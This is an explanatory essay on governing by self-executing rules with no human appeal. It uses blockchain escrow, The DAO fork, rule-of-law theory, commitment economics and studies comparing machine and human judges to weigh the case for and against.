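# Rule by Protocol: The Case For and Against Institutions With No Human Courts or Appeal

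## What rule by protocol means and what an appeal does

Rule by protocol is government by fixed, self-executing rules that no human official can interpret, suspend or reverse in a particular case. A program would do work that courts and government offices do now, such as paying a pension, transferring a house or imposing a fine. People would still write the program, but once it was running, nobody would have the authority to rule that the result in a person's case was wrong.

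No state governs itself this way, so the only evidence comes from partial cases: benefit agencies that let software stop payments, blockchains that hold money under rules no bank can override, and experiments that compare machines with human judges. Writers take four broad positions. Some want rules that officials cannot bend, because they expect officials to favor their friends. Some would accept a machine as judge if it judged better than people do. Others think a person must answer for each legal decision. Others would automate most decisions but let anyone who thinks the machine got theirs wrong appeal to a human.

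In an appeal, someone other than the original decision-maker reconsiders a decision and has the power to reverse it. The most obvious use of an appeal is to correct errors. The possibility of appeal also gives the original decision-maker a reason to take care, and when an appeal court publishes its reasoning, everyone else learns what a vague rule means. Rule by protocol deliberately gives up these benefits. Its defenders argue that the power to reverse wrong decisions can also be used to overturn correct ones.

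### Advice, decision and final decision

Discussions of automated government often fail to distinguish between arrangements that differ in whether a human has the final say. In the first, a machine only advises an official. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), which Stewart (2026) discusses in *Beyond Explanation*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, but a judge still passes the sentence. In the second, a machine decides subject to appeal. Software may refuse a mortgage or stop a benefit without a human judging the case, which is called an automated decision, but the person can then appeal to someone with the power to change it. In the third, the machine's decision is final, and only this arrangement is rule by protocol.

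Advice is not always the easiest of these to challenge because, as Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the person affected has to work out both how the program reached its output and how the official used it. An official can misuse a sound prediction or make up for a bad one. If an official approves every recommendation without reading it, the program is in effect making the decision, even if the written procedure calls its output advice.

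### Fixed code and learned models

"Machine" can mean either fixed code or a learned model, which are quite different. Fixed code is a set of instructions that somebody wrote, such as "if the deadline has passed and no delivery report has arrived, return the money." Anyone who can read the code can predict what it will do with a given input. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from statistical patterns in past cases. Nobody wrote the rule it uses to refuse a loan, and often nobody can state it.

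*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proposes definitions that help show where a learned model can go wrong. A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, which it cannot observe. By the lender's own aims, the right decision is to lend exactly when she will. But the lender sees only features x, such as her income and debts, so the best it can do is to lend when p(x), the probability of repayment given those features, exceeds some threshold τ. It does not know p(x) either, so it applies a trained model's estimate to the applicant's record. The decision can be wrong because the features leave out something that matters, the record contains mistakes, or the estimate is inaccurate.

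Estimating p(x) is difficult because developers could have trained many models that the data support equally well, and these models disagree about individual people. Suppose 70 per cent of them would refuse this applicant and 30 per cent would lend. Whichever decision p(x) warrants, a model drawn at random from the set gets her case wrong with probability at least 0.3. In general, the bound is the smaller of the two shares, assuming an accurate record. A program that only checks whether a report arrived before a deadline doesn't have this problem.

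Arguments about fixed code often fail for learned models, and vice versa. The argument that everyone can know the rule in advance works well for published code but poorly for a model that nobody can read. The argument that a system can cope with cases nobody foresaw favours learned models, if anything. Hassan and De Filippi say machine-learned rules adapt in a way that resembles the flexibility of ordinary legal language, but warn that they may discriminate against minorities and damage the principle that one law holds for all. Freezing a model so that nobody can retrain it makes it stable, but no easier to read. Rule by protocol usually means fixed code, and the working examples are blockchains.

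### An escrow, step by step

A blockchain is a record of transactions. Many computers keep copies of it and add to it under shared software rules, so no single participant can rewrite it alone. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves assets when coded conditions are met. One common use is escrow. In ordinary escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. *Escrow*, from a catalogue of blockchain designs by Australia's science agency, CSIRO, describes how a program can replace the third party. Suppose Ana buys a bicycle from Ben for 100 tokens.

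1. Ben writes the terms as a smart contract and puts it on the blockchain: pay the seller if a report of delivery arrives within seven days, otherwise refund the buyer. Nobody can alter the code after that.
2. Ana sends 100 tokens to the contract. Neither she nor Ben can now withdraw them at will.
3. Ben ships the bicycle.
4. An oracle reports the delivery. An oracle is the source that tells a smart contract about facts outside the blockchain. Here it might be the courier's tracking system.
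5. The contract compares the report with its conditions and sends the tokens to Ben. If seven days pass with no report, or the oracle reports a failed delivery, the tokens go back to Ana.

Neither party has to trust the other or pay an agent, but the conditions must be drafted carefully. CSIRO notes that "within seven days" is usable only once somebody has settled when the seven days begin and whether Ben must ship the bicycle by the deadline or Ana must receive it by then.

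Now suppose the bicycle arrives with a cracked frame. The courier scans the parcel, the oracle reports delivery and the program pays Ben, because none of its steps depends on the bicycle's condition.

Removing the oracle does not help much. Vyper's *Safe Remote Purchases*, a teaching example in the documentation for a smart-contract programming language, relies on deposits instead. For an item priced at 100 tokens, the seller and buyer each lock up 200, and the buyer's 200 includes the price. When the buyer confirms receipt, she gets 100 back and the seller gets 300. Only the buyer can confirm, and nobody can cancel after the purchase. A buyer who receives a cracked bicycle can therefore confirm and lose the price, or refuse and leave all 400 tokens stuck, including her 200. She loses less money by confirming. Her threat to refuse might push the seller to settle, since his 200 is locked up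 too, but the program has no partial refund, so he would have to pay her separately.

The only remaining way to undo a payment is a fork, which is a change to the blockchain's rules or record. A fork splits the chain in two if some participants refuse it, and nobody would make one just to reverse the payment for a bicycle.

Smart contracts can also run an organisation by controlling its funds and votes. Such an organisation is called a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. The most prominent early one, named The DAO, ran on Ethereum, a blockchain designed for smart contracts. According to O'Hara (2017) in *Smart Contracts*, investors paid in Ethereum's currency and received votes in proportion to what they paid. If they voted for a proposal, a smart contract released money to it. The DAO raised $150 million in May 2016.

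### What there is to contest

Ana might dispute the facts, saying the bicycle never came because the courier scanned it at the wrong house. She might accept the facts but dispute how the rule applies, arguing that handing over a broken bicycle is not "delivery" of what she bought. Or she might dispute the rule itself, arguing that no one should hold a buyer to a term that pays the seller on a courier's scan and leaves no time for inspection. A court could hear any of these complaints. The escrow contract provides no way to raise them once Ana has paid in, though the three complaints do not all have the same outcome.

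The oracle settles disputes about facts, because the contract treats whatever the oracle reports about the delivery as true. Ana may get the courier to correct its records before the oracle reports, but a later correction has no effect. A designer could make the contract wait a few days and check the report against a second source. This would catch some errors but add a delay, and the result of the check would still be final.

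Running code has no separate step for applying a rule, because executing the program applies it. Whether a broken bicycle counts as delivered depends on how Ben wrote the condition, or on the oracle operator's practice in deciding what to report. Somebody's judgement still settles the matter, but that person may now be someone who has never heard of Ana, and they don't owe her reasons.

Ana could have declined the rule at the start, but after that she needs a fork. O'Hara lists situations where this causes harm: the parties misunderstood the code, somebody wrote it badly, or one side misled or coerced the other. Contract law lets a court intervene in each of them.

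Ana can still sue Ben in an ordinary court to get her money back, because the smart contract operates inside a state that has judges. Full rule by protocol would remove those judges, so blockchain cases tend to understate what people who lose under it would face. A designer can also build an appeal into the contract. CSIRO lists Kleros Escrow, which attaches a dispute-resolution platform to the payment, among the known uses of escrow contracts. When a contract waits for a human ruling, people still decide the dispute and only the payment is automated.

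### Contestation, explanation and recourse

Contestability is the power of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong. People often confuse it with explanation, which gives the person the reasons for the decision, and with recourse, which shows her what to change about herself to get a better result next time.

Huang and Grote use the case of a job applicant whom a program has rejected. If she learns that one more internship would have got her an interview, she has recourse. She can do an internship before a future application, which assumes that the rejection was sound and that she and the employer are cooperating. If she learns that she would have got the interview had she been white, she can't use that to improve her next application, but she has strong grounds to demand that the employer revoke the decision. Contesting a past decision in this way sets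 her against the employer, who may prefer that she never find the error. Her evidence might be enough to trigger a review or, by a higher standard, enough to overturn the result. Huang and Grote adopt the lower standard and define contestability as the provision of information that could support a challenge. The power to contest also requires someone who is obliged to act on that information.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three kinds of evidence should overturn a decision: false data about the person, relevant evidence that the model's features leave out, and disagreement among equally good models. They find the usual technical explanations inadequate because, at best, these show that the model errs somewhere near the person's case, and it may still be right about hers. Their account holds decision-makers to their own standards, so it covers disputes about the facts and how a rule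 was applied, but not disputes about the rule itself.

The escrow example shows how explanation, recourse and contestation differ. Ana has a full explanation, because she can inspect the code and the transactions. She also has recourse, because next time she can choose a contract with an inspection period. But she cannot contest the payment. Stewart distinguishes five ways in which a challenge can fail. The person may get no reason, a reason but no evidence to test it, or evidence but no forum to take it to. The forum may have no clear standards, or a successful challenge may produce no correction. The transparency of a public blockchain is a real merit because it gives Ana reasons and evidence, but it does not give her a forum in which to contest the payment.

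Stewart also surveyed 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among those with a result, challengers who had at least partial access to the evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and those without access in 1 of 11. This difference is weak evidence that access causes success, because a single researcher coded the cases and Stewart thinks the way disputes come to be litigated almost certainly accounts for the association. In six cases in the set, challengers with full access to the evidence sued online platforms and lost every time because an American statute, Section 230, shields platforms from liability. Although six is a small number, these cases show that evidence doesn't help a challenger when nobody has the power to act on it.

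### Legality and due process

The rule of law is the ideal that power is exercised through public, general and stable rules that bind officials too. Its best-known specification comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who in *The Morality of Law* (1964) listed eight requirements that a system of rules must meet to count as law:

1. There are general rules, and not just orders case by case.
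2. The people under the rules can find out what they are.
3. The rules govern future conduct and do not reach back into the past.
4. People can understand them.
5. They do not contradict one another.
6. They do not demand the impossible.
7. They do not change so often that nobody can plan by them.
8. Officials act in accordance with the rules as announced.

Fixed code does rather well. The escrow terms were public before Ana paid, nobody can change them without her knowledge, and the code carries out the announced rule without an official. Clarity is weaker, because Ana can read the terms only if she can read the programming language. A learned model is weak on both publicity and clarity, and frequent retraining would also make it less stable.

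Fuller counted the right of appeal among the devices that keep officials to the announced rule. A program that cannot depart from its rule does not need appeals for that purpose, but it may still need them when following the rule gives a bad result. The escrow contract did exactly what its terms provided, and Ana still paid full price for a broken bicycle.

Due process is the procedure owed to a person before or after a decision against them, chiefly notice, a hearing and an impartial decider. The United States Constitution forbids the government to take life, liberty or property without it, and English lawyers call much the same requirements natural justice. The published terms gave Ana some notice. The program has no stake in the outcome, although Ben, who wrote it, does. But Ana gets no hearing at all, and under procedural theories of the rule of law, hearings matter for reasons beyond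 catching errors.

### How "code is law" became a principle

The slogan of rule by protocol began as an observation about the internet. In *The Code Is the Law*, a magazine column, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig (1999) argued that the design of software shapes people's liberties as much as statutes do. He called Silicon Valley's software "West Coast Code" and acts of Congress "East Coast Code", and wanted readers to ask whose interests each served. A longer essay, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (Lessig, 2000), gives the example of an online identity system, which can certify only that a user is an adult or can disclose her name, address and age. The designers' choice between these regulates her privacy. Since people write the code, Lessig asked whether the public would have any part in writing it. Both pieces read more like a warning about the power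 of software than a recommendation that it prevail over law.

Myers, in *"Code Is Law" Shall Be The Whole Of The Law*, describes how Ethereum's early users turned the descriptive phrase "code is law" into a norm. The phrase fitted smart contracts more literally than it fitted Lessig's case, because a smart contract runs without further human control. Legal scholars had already coined the term *lex cryptographica* in 2015, which a review of the book *Blockchain and the Law* defines as "rules administered through self-executing smart contracts and decentralized (autonomous) organizations". The DAO included the idea in its terms of sale. According to the disclaimer in DAO Wiki's *Token*, buyers could use their tokens only under the terms of the smart contract code.

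In June 2016 an attacker exploited a bug in that code and drained about $55 million. O'Hara observed that if the code was the contract, the contract permitted whatever the attacker did. Ethereum's developers wrote a fork that recovered the money, and most of the network adopted it. A minority refused and kept the old chain going as Ethereum Classic. Ethereum Classic's declaration of independence (2016) dates the split to July 20, at block 1,920,000.

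*Code is Law and the Quest for Justice* (Arvicco, 2016) explains the dissenters' principle that "code is law" by comparing it to the law of gravity. A piano pushed out of a window will fall, but that does not make it legal to push one. Transactions on the chain are final in the same sense. Arvicco argues that to start reversing thefts, the community would need a judge, a body of law, due process and an appeal procedure, and it had none of these. Reversing just one theft would be worse, because victims would then depend on whom they knew. Nearly a decade later, *Why Ethereum Classic Endures* (Burns, 2025) describes the principle in moral terms instead, as "a moral commitment to the permanence of truth".

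Myers argues that the norm contradicts itself, because in 2016 people had to choose which version of the software to run. Their choice determined which code was law, on Ethereum Classic as much as on the main chain. This objection is sound against anyone who thinks that code rules by itself, but it is weaker against Arvicco, who can treat finality as a policy that people adopt and keep. O’Hara objects to substituting code for law at all. People can challenge a law in court or break it, as civil rights campaigners did, whereas software prevents the forbidden act.

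Arvicco's essay ends by leaving every dispute outside the blockchain to the legal system, which he calls a "time-tested way" of settling them. Rule by protocol is the stronger proposal that the program should replace the legal system.

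## The case for rules that no official can bend

A judge who can waive a fine for a good reason can also waive it for a friend, for a bribe or under a threat. People who favour rule by protocol think this danger comes with discretion itself, however carefully a state picks its judges, and they would give up the good exceptions to prevent the bad ones. Their main arguments come from writers who were mostly concerned with payments, contracts or economic policy and did not call for abolishing courts, so a defender of full rule by protocol has to extend those arguments beyond their original purposes.

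### Trust as vulnerability

Nick Szabo, the computer scientist who coined the term "smart contract", traced the idea back to the vending machine, which takes coins and releases a drink and change according to the displayed price. A shop assistant could give a friend a free drink or refuse to serve someone she disliked, but the machine can do neither. In his essay collection *Proof of Stake* (2022), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin quotes Szabo's condition for this to work, which is that breaking into the machine must cost more than the till holds.

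In *The God Protocols*, Szabo (1997) imagined the ideal go-between as a deity on everybody's side. Each party would send God its information in confidence, and God would return the right result and reveal nothing else. Real go-betweens are human, but Szabo complained that poor security forces people to treat them almost as gods.

Szabo developed the complaint in *Trusted Third Parties are Security Holes* (2001). Following a suggestion from other computer scientists, he replaced the word "trusts" with "is vulnerable to". An escrow agent can rob a buyer who trusts it. His main example came from his own work on a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. Internet standards required every secure web server to have a certificate from one, so these companies decided who could run a secure site. Verisign, the most popular, could charge several hundred dollars for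 a certificate when the security software cost a few dollars.

In his 2001 essay, Szabo objected to cost, unreliability and gatekeeping, and did not mention bribery. He came closer to the subject in *Money, Blockchains, and Social Scalability* (2017), where he contrasted blockchains with payment companies that depend on "sometimes corruptible bureaucracies". The argument extends easily to government. An official who can make exceptions controls something valuable, which gives people a reason to bribe or threaten her. They have no such reason if nobody can make exceptions.

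A right of appeal protects people against a bribed official only if whoever hears the appeal is harder to corrupt. Suppose a rich litigant who is in the wrong can corrupt any given official one time in ten, and whoever loses always appeals. The official who hears the appeal will correct nine in ten of the corrupt decisions, but she will also overturn one in ten of the honest ones. The rich litigant still wins 10 per cent of the time, because the outcome depends only on whether the last official is honest. A panel of three judges who decide by majority does better, because the litigant has to corrupt at least two of them. If each judge's chance of being corrupted is independent of the others', he succeeds 2.8 per cent of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³).

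Szabo recommended much the same remedy for computer systems, spreading a trusted task over several parties so that the result is right even if some are dishonest. His premise therefore supports making officials harder to corrupt as much as it supports removing them.

He also accepted that no protocol is free of trusted parties, and that anyone who isn't an expert programmer must put a great deal of faith in a blockchain's developers. A person who wants a favour can approach whoever writes the rule or runs the oracle. In *Blockchain and Trust* (2019), the security specialist Bruce Schneier objects that blockchains only move some trust from institutions to technology, and that when the technology fails "there is no recourse".

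Szabo thought a legal ruling should never justify rewriting Bitcoin's record, but that people could still turn to ordinary courts. A court could order a user to send the money back in a new transaction, or confiscate the secret keys that control her coins. He had little patience with "utopian schemes" for designing institutions from scratch, and thought adapting the old ones would usually work better.

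### Credible neutrality

People who agree to replace an official with a rule still have to agree on the rule, and they may not trust each other to write it. Buterin addresses this problem in *Credible Neutrality as a Guiding Principle*, an essay for the website Nakamoto. He uses "mechanism" to mean a procedure that turns many people's inputs into a decision and gives them incentives to take part honestly. Auctions, elections and private property are all examples.

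A mechanism is credibly neutral if anyone can easily see from its design alone that it does not discriminate for or against specific people. One of Buterin's examples is "Anyone who mines a block gets 2 ETH". (A block is a batch of transactions, miners were the people whose computers competed to add the next one, and ETH is Ethereum's currency.) A rule that gives Bob 1,000 coins because he has written a lot of code is not credibly neutral, even if Bob deserves the money.

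A fair design is not enough by itself. Each participant has to see that it is fair, and see that the others see it too, because nobody wants to depend on a system that everyone else may abandon tomorrow. Buterin gives four rules for designing one:

1. Do not write specific people or specific outcomes into the mechanism. The result should come from what the participants do.
2. Publish the code, and let anyone verify that it runs as published. The participants' own data can stay private.
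3. Keep it simple.
4. Do not change it too often.

Simplicity matters because complicated rules make favours easier to hide. Suppose a minister wants to spare her brother's company a business tax. If the tax has a single rate, she can't help him without cutting everyone's bill. But if the formula has fifty adjustable numbers, for things like location, age, staff and exports, she can probably find a combination that helps her brother and hardly anybody else, without naming him. Buterin argues that a designer with only one or two numbers to adjust can still favour a broad group, such as the rich, but not a narrow one.

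Fuller wanted stable rules so that people could plan, while Buterin wants them because frequent changes help insiders. A minister who sets a tax knows which companies will gain from it that day, but not which will gain in ten years, when some will have closed and others will have moved. Each time she amends the tax, she can use current information to choose who gains. Buterin describes this as resetting the clock on the "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's phrase for choosing rules without knowing one's own place under them.

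A mechanism can follow all four rules and still have very unequal effects. Buterin grants that neutrality is never total, since mining rewards favour people who can get hardware and cheap electricity, and markets favour the wealthy. The DAO's voting rule singled nobody out, but it gave the largest investors the most say. Zou reviews two books by legal scholars in *Code: And Other Laws of Blockchain*, and thinks one of the books should have covered more fully whether blockchain governance may lead to "techno plutocracies".

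The problem could be worse in government. A rule that everyone must claim a benefit in person applies to all alike, but it shuts out a man who cannot leave his bed. An official could make an exception for him, but she would be using the same power that the minister wanted to use for her brother. The designers could write the exception into the rule instead, but each exception makes the rule more complicated and so gives them more room for favours.

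Buterin himself warns against "neutrality maximalism", the view that if people cannot do something with complete neutrality, they should not do it at all. In his example, a blockchain can pay miners by a fixed rule because anyone can verify who mined a block. Verifying who is a useful developer is much harder, so a purist would pay developers nothing. That treats all developers equally but leaves the blockchain short of development, and Buterin doubts that the last 20 per cent of miners contribute more than the developers do. A community that accepts only strictly neutral mechanisms will solve only the problems that suit them. Much of what courts do, such as deciding whether a witness is lying, looks more like judging who is a useful developer than verifying who mined a block.

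He therefore wants mechanisms to be effective as well as neutral, and points out that one can be "both credibly neutral and terrible", as critics often say of patents. Where nobody has found a neutral mechanism yet, he would accept a less neutral one for a time, with safeguards such as an expiry date.

He had also left room for human judges in a 2014 essay, reprinted in *Proof of Stake*. In his example, an employer pays 200 units of currency into a smart contract for an employee's work. A program cannot easily verify whether she has done the job, so the two sides name a judge. The contract pays her if the employer or the judge signs a message that she did the job, and refunds the employer if she or the judge signs a message that she did not. The judge cannot award her 600 units, keep the money or declare the arrangement illegal. The parties can also require two out of three judges to agree.

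As with Kleros Escrow, people still decide the dispute, but the contract limits what a bribe can buy to the 200 units it holds. The same limit means the employee has no remedy inside the contract if she complains that the terms were unlawful. Buterin conceded in the essay that sometimes "a society ruled by algorithms is just not quite good enough".

### Commitment

Economists have another argument for binding a ruler to fixed rules, one that does not depend on bribery or favouritism. Suppose a miller can spend 60 coins on a mill that will earn 100, and the ruler promises to tax him only 20.

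| What happens | Miller's gain | Ruler's gain |
|---|---|---|
| The miller does not build | 0 | 0 |
| The miller builds and the ruler takes 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The miller builds and the ruler takes everything | −60 | 100 |

Once the mill has earned its 100 coins, the ruler can keep her promise and take 20 or break it and take all 100, so she breaks it. The miller foresees this and does not build, which leaves them both with nothing. If the ruler could make seizure impossible, he would build under any tax below 40 and both would gain, with the ruler collecting 20 coins at the tax she promised.

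Repeated dealings may solve the problem. Suppose the miller would make the same investment every year, but never again after a seizure. If the ruler values a coin next year at δ coins today, always keeping her promise is worth 20/(1 − δ) coins to her, counting this year's tax. δ must be above 0.8 for that to exceed the 100 coins she could seize. A ruler who expects to lose power soon, or who needs money for a war, may well value next year's coins less than that.

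A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when the ruler makes it but no longer best when she has to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even a benevolent government has this problem, although it shares its citizens' aims and knows exactly what its policies will do. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) remarks that it is easy to see why people complain about a greedy despot, but that it was surprising to find trouble even in a society of identical households.

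One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to live. If people build houses there anyway, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. People who know this build there, and the government then builds the levees. If the government could bind itself never to protect the plain, nobody would move there.

The mathematics isolates what the government leaves out. In the two-period version, citizens' welfare S depends on the government's policies π₁ and π₂ and on the citizens' own decisions x₁ and x₂. Citizens choose x₁ partly by forecasting π₂. By the second period x₁ is in the past, so a government that picks the best π₂ at that point takes x₁ as given. A government that committed itself in advance would also have counted this term:

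(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The part before the multiplication sign measures how much the expected policy changes what people do beforehand. The bracket measures how much that change affects welfare, directly and through later decisions. If either is zero, the government loses nothing by waiting to decide. On the flood plain neither is zero, because people build there when they expect levees, and their houses make society worse off.

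Kydland and Prescott applied the same reasoning to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls when inflation is higher than people expected, which tempts a government to raise inflation unexpectedly. People come to expect this, so inflation rises and unemployment stays where it was. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), this work led to the central bank reforms that many countries undertook from the early 1990s. Those reforms typically gave the job of keeping prices stable to a committee of officials protected from ministers, not to a program.

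England after 1688 is an older example. Douglass North and Barry Weingast, in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), argued that lenders had good reason to distrust the Stuart kings, who forced loans on their subjects and did not reliably repay them. After the revolution, Parliament controlled the Crown's finances and judges became more independent of the king. The government could then borrow far more than before, and in time at lower interest. Economic historians dispute how much of this the new institutions caused. But if North and Weingast are right, lenders trusted the government because Parliament could change the law and courts could hear complaints, and rule by protocol would remove those powers.

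Courts can strengthen a commitment because an appeal can enforce an existing policy instead of changing it. Kydland and Prescott worried about a government that picks a new policy after people have acted. If the law sets the miller's tax at 20 coins and a collector takes 50, an independent judge who orders him to return 30 makes the ruler's promise easier to believe. A defender of rule by protocol can answer that judges also reinterpret laws, and that their independence lasts only as long as the ruler respects it. That answer is serious in a country where the ruler already controls the courts, but much weaker elsewhere.

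Commitment also preserves bad rules. If the ruler had fixed the tax at 50 forever, the miller would lose 10 coins by building, and nobody could lower it. A tax of 20 would be just as harmful in a year when drought cut the mill's earnings to 10, unless the rule made an exception for droughts.

Patents raise the same difficulty. Kydland and Prescott observed that once a product exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, so inventors need some assurance that the government will not allow this. But the government must also choose how long patents last, weighing the incentive to invent against the cost of a monopoly. If it chooses badly and nobody can revise the term, inventors get certainty while everyone else keeps paying for the mistake.

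### Exit instead of appeal

Defenders of rule by protocol often say that a person who dislikes the rules can leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. An appeal is a kind of voice that somebody has a duty to answer. People can exit without getting anyone to agree with them, and designers who fear losing users have a reason to treat them well. In his essay on neutrality, Buterin suggests making exit easier where voice may fail. Developers could, for example, build a risky mechanism as a separate layer on top of a blockchain, so that its users can abandon it together if it goes wrong.

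The Ethereum Foundation (2026), the non-profit that was Ethereum's original steward, set out a current version of this view in a mandate published on 13 March 2026. Its ultimate goal is for Ethereum to pass a "walkaway test": the system should keep working and evolving even if the Foundation and today's core developers disappeared. It wants no kill switches in the technology and a protocol that resists legal restriction as well as technical attack. It also says that "no social layer should override protocol guarantees lightly". The word "lightly" leaves some room for a rescue like the one that followed the attack on The DAO.

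The mandate lists the right to leave an unfavourable system among the things users need, but it does not mention an appeal. The Foundation requires its own work to be open source so that anyone can fork it. Where people rely on an intermediary, such as a company that relays their transactions, it wants developers to build a way around it where possible. But the Foundation says that it is not a government and cannot force a fork, and it describes Ethereum as a refuge from states and companies for people who choose to use it. Under full rule by protocol, people would be subject to the program whether or not they had chosen it.

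Leaving usually involves some risk or expense, even on a blockchain. The Foundation acknowledges that complicated migrations expose users to risks, and that most people use Ethereum through wallets, exchanges and other services that are partly centralised. The more people would lose by leaving, the worse those who control the rules can treat them before they go. If leaving costs someone 30 coins, whoever controls the rules can take almost 30 coins from them before leaving is worth it.

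The miller is worse off still. Before he builds, he can take his 60 coins to another country. Afterwards, the money is in a building he can't move, so threatening to leave won't stop a ruler who wants the 100 coins it has earned. Leaving wouldn't get Ana her money back for the cracked bicycle either.

One person cannot usefully fork the whole system alone. The Foundation observes that money has no meaning unless somebody else recognises it, and the same is true of a land register. A woman who loses her house through an error in the register could copy the software and correct the entry, but she would be the owner only on her copy. Two blockchains can record different balances for the same person indefinitely, but only one family can have the house, so someone would have to decide which register the police should enforce.

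## The case for machine judges, judged by their results

Szabo and Buterin wanted rules that leave officials as little as possible to decide. Other writers would let a machine decide even cases that call for judgement, provided it does so at least as well as the people it replaces. They judge it by the quality, cost and consistency of its decisions. A learned model could apply a vague standard such as "reasonable care" case by case, so this position does not require rigid rules. It also allows appeals to a human. But if a machine decides better than any human reviewer, letting the reviewer overrule it will usually make the results worse, so the argument can be extended to a system without human courts.

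Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, calls the underlying attitude "outcome-thinking". He likes to tell neurosurgeons that patients don't want neurosurgeons, they want health. In *Online Courts and the Future of Justice* (2019), he argues similarly that people with a legal dispute want it resolved, and that a judge in a courtroom is only one way to resolve it. On this view, Ana wants the right decision about the 100 tokens she paid for a cracked bicycle, and it should not matter to her who or what makes it. But if she also wants somebody to hear her out, or wants Ben told publicly that he was in the wrong, comparing only the decisions will leave out things she values.

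### Volokh's test

*Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) gives the most detailed proposal for testing whether a machine is good enough. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, imagines a contest in which a program and, say, ten average human judges write opinions on the same ten cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who or what wrote each one. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human.

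Volokh compares a machine judge with the average human judge for the job, because courts can't hire only the best judges. A program meant for the Supreme Court would have to match experienced appellate judges, while one meant for minor trials would face a lower standard. Either program would have to write opinions, because he thinks the public would not trust rulings given without reasons.

The panel would score the opinions on persuasiveness, not correctness. Volokh chose this criterion because experts disagree about the correct answer, and even a single expert may find several answers defensible, but each can still say whether an opinion convinced her.

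From this he draws what he expects to be his most controversial claim, that a program able to write winning briefs could judge cases with little further work. It would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result, then adopt the most persuasive of these. In Ana's case, it might write one opinion that a broken bicycle does not count as "delivery" and another that the courier's scan was all the contract required. If it estimates that the panel would accept the first 70 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, Ana gets her refund.

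Persuasion is a poor test of fact-finding, because a convincing account of events may be false. Volokh therefore proposes a separate contest using recorded testimony in which some witnesses lie and others are mistaken. The organisers would know the truth from evidence they withheld from the contestants. He thinks a good fact-finding program may be much harder to build than one that writes good opinions, though he notes that humans aren't very good at finding facts either.

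Salinas et al. (2026) come closest to testing AI against human experts in law. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026), sixteen American law professors compared answers to 40 typical contracts-course questions in a blinded evaluation. They rated the AI answers above their colleagues' and flagged 3.53 per cent of the AI answers as harmful, compared with 12.06 per cent of the professors' answers. But the task was tutoring, and a short answer for a student is much easier to write than a judgment on a disputed record.

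The results were worse when models had to write judgments. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model called Bielik took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. They scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90 per cent. The examiners thought one model's written work would be disqualified outright, and warned that another's "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". This matters for Volokh's test, because a panel in a hurry might have passed that work.

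### How much human judges vary

How hard Volokh's standard is to meet depends on how good human judges are. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, argues that they are worse than most people assume because their decisions are noisy, meaning that they vary when the cases are alike. He distinguishes this from bias, which is error in one direction. *Noise* (2021), which he wrote with Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, describes a 1974 study in which fifty American judges set sentences from identical case files. For the same extortion case, one judge would have imposed twenty years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and another three years and no fine.

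In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), Sunstein argues that algorithms eliminate noise and so reduce both unequal treatment and error. Noise adds to error because the average squared error of a set of decisions equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. Suppose the right sentence for some crime is 24 months, and human judges give 26 months on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Their average squared error is 2² + 10² = 104. A program that always gives 32 months has an average squared error of 8² = 64, so it is more accurate by this measure even though it is four times as biased. Sunstein acknowledges that an algorithm can perpetuate discrimination if its designers train it on the results of discrimination.

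Asylum decisions show how widely judges can differ in real cases. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag examined about 140,000 decisions by 225 American immigration judges. A Colombian applicant in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of asylum before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another in the same building. If the two judges received a similar mix of cases, as random assignment should ensure, they would have disagreed about at least 83 per cent of the applicants. The study doesn't show which judge followed the law more closely. A program could be equally consistent whether it granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombians or 88 per cent, so someone would still have to decide how strict it should be.

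Bail is easier to assess, because a defendant either comes back to court or does not. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors trained a program on New York City cases to predict who would fail to appear, which is what New York law tells judges to consider. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers relied on differences in leniency among judges with similar cases. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, had the program choose which of them to jail until it was as strict as the stricter judges, and counted how many of the rest had missed court.

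In simulations of bail decisions, a program that ranked defendants by risk could reduce missed appearances by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing missed appearances. Judges had released almost half of the defendants whom the program ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released failed to appear. This is good evidence that a program can predict better than judges, but weaker evidence that it makes better bail decisions overall, because a judge may knowingly release a risky defendant who is the only person caring for a child.

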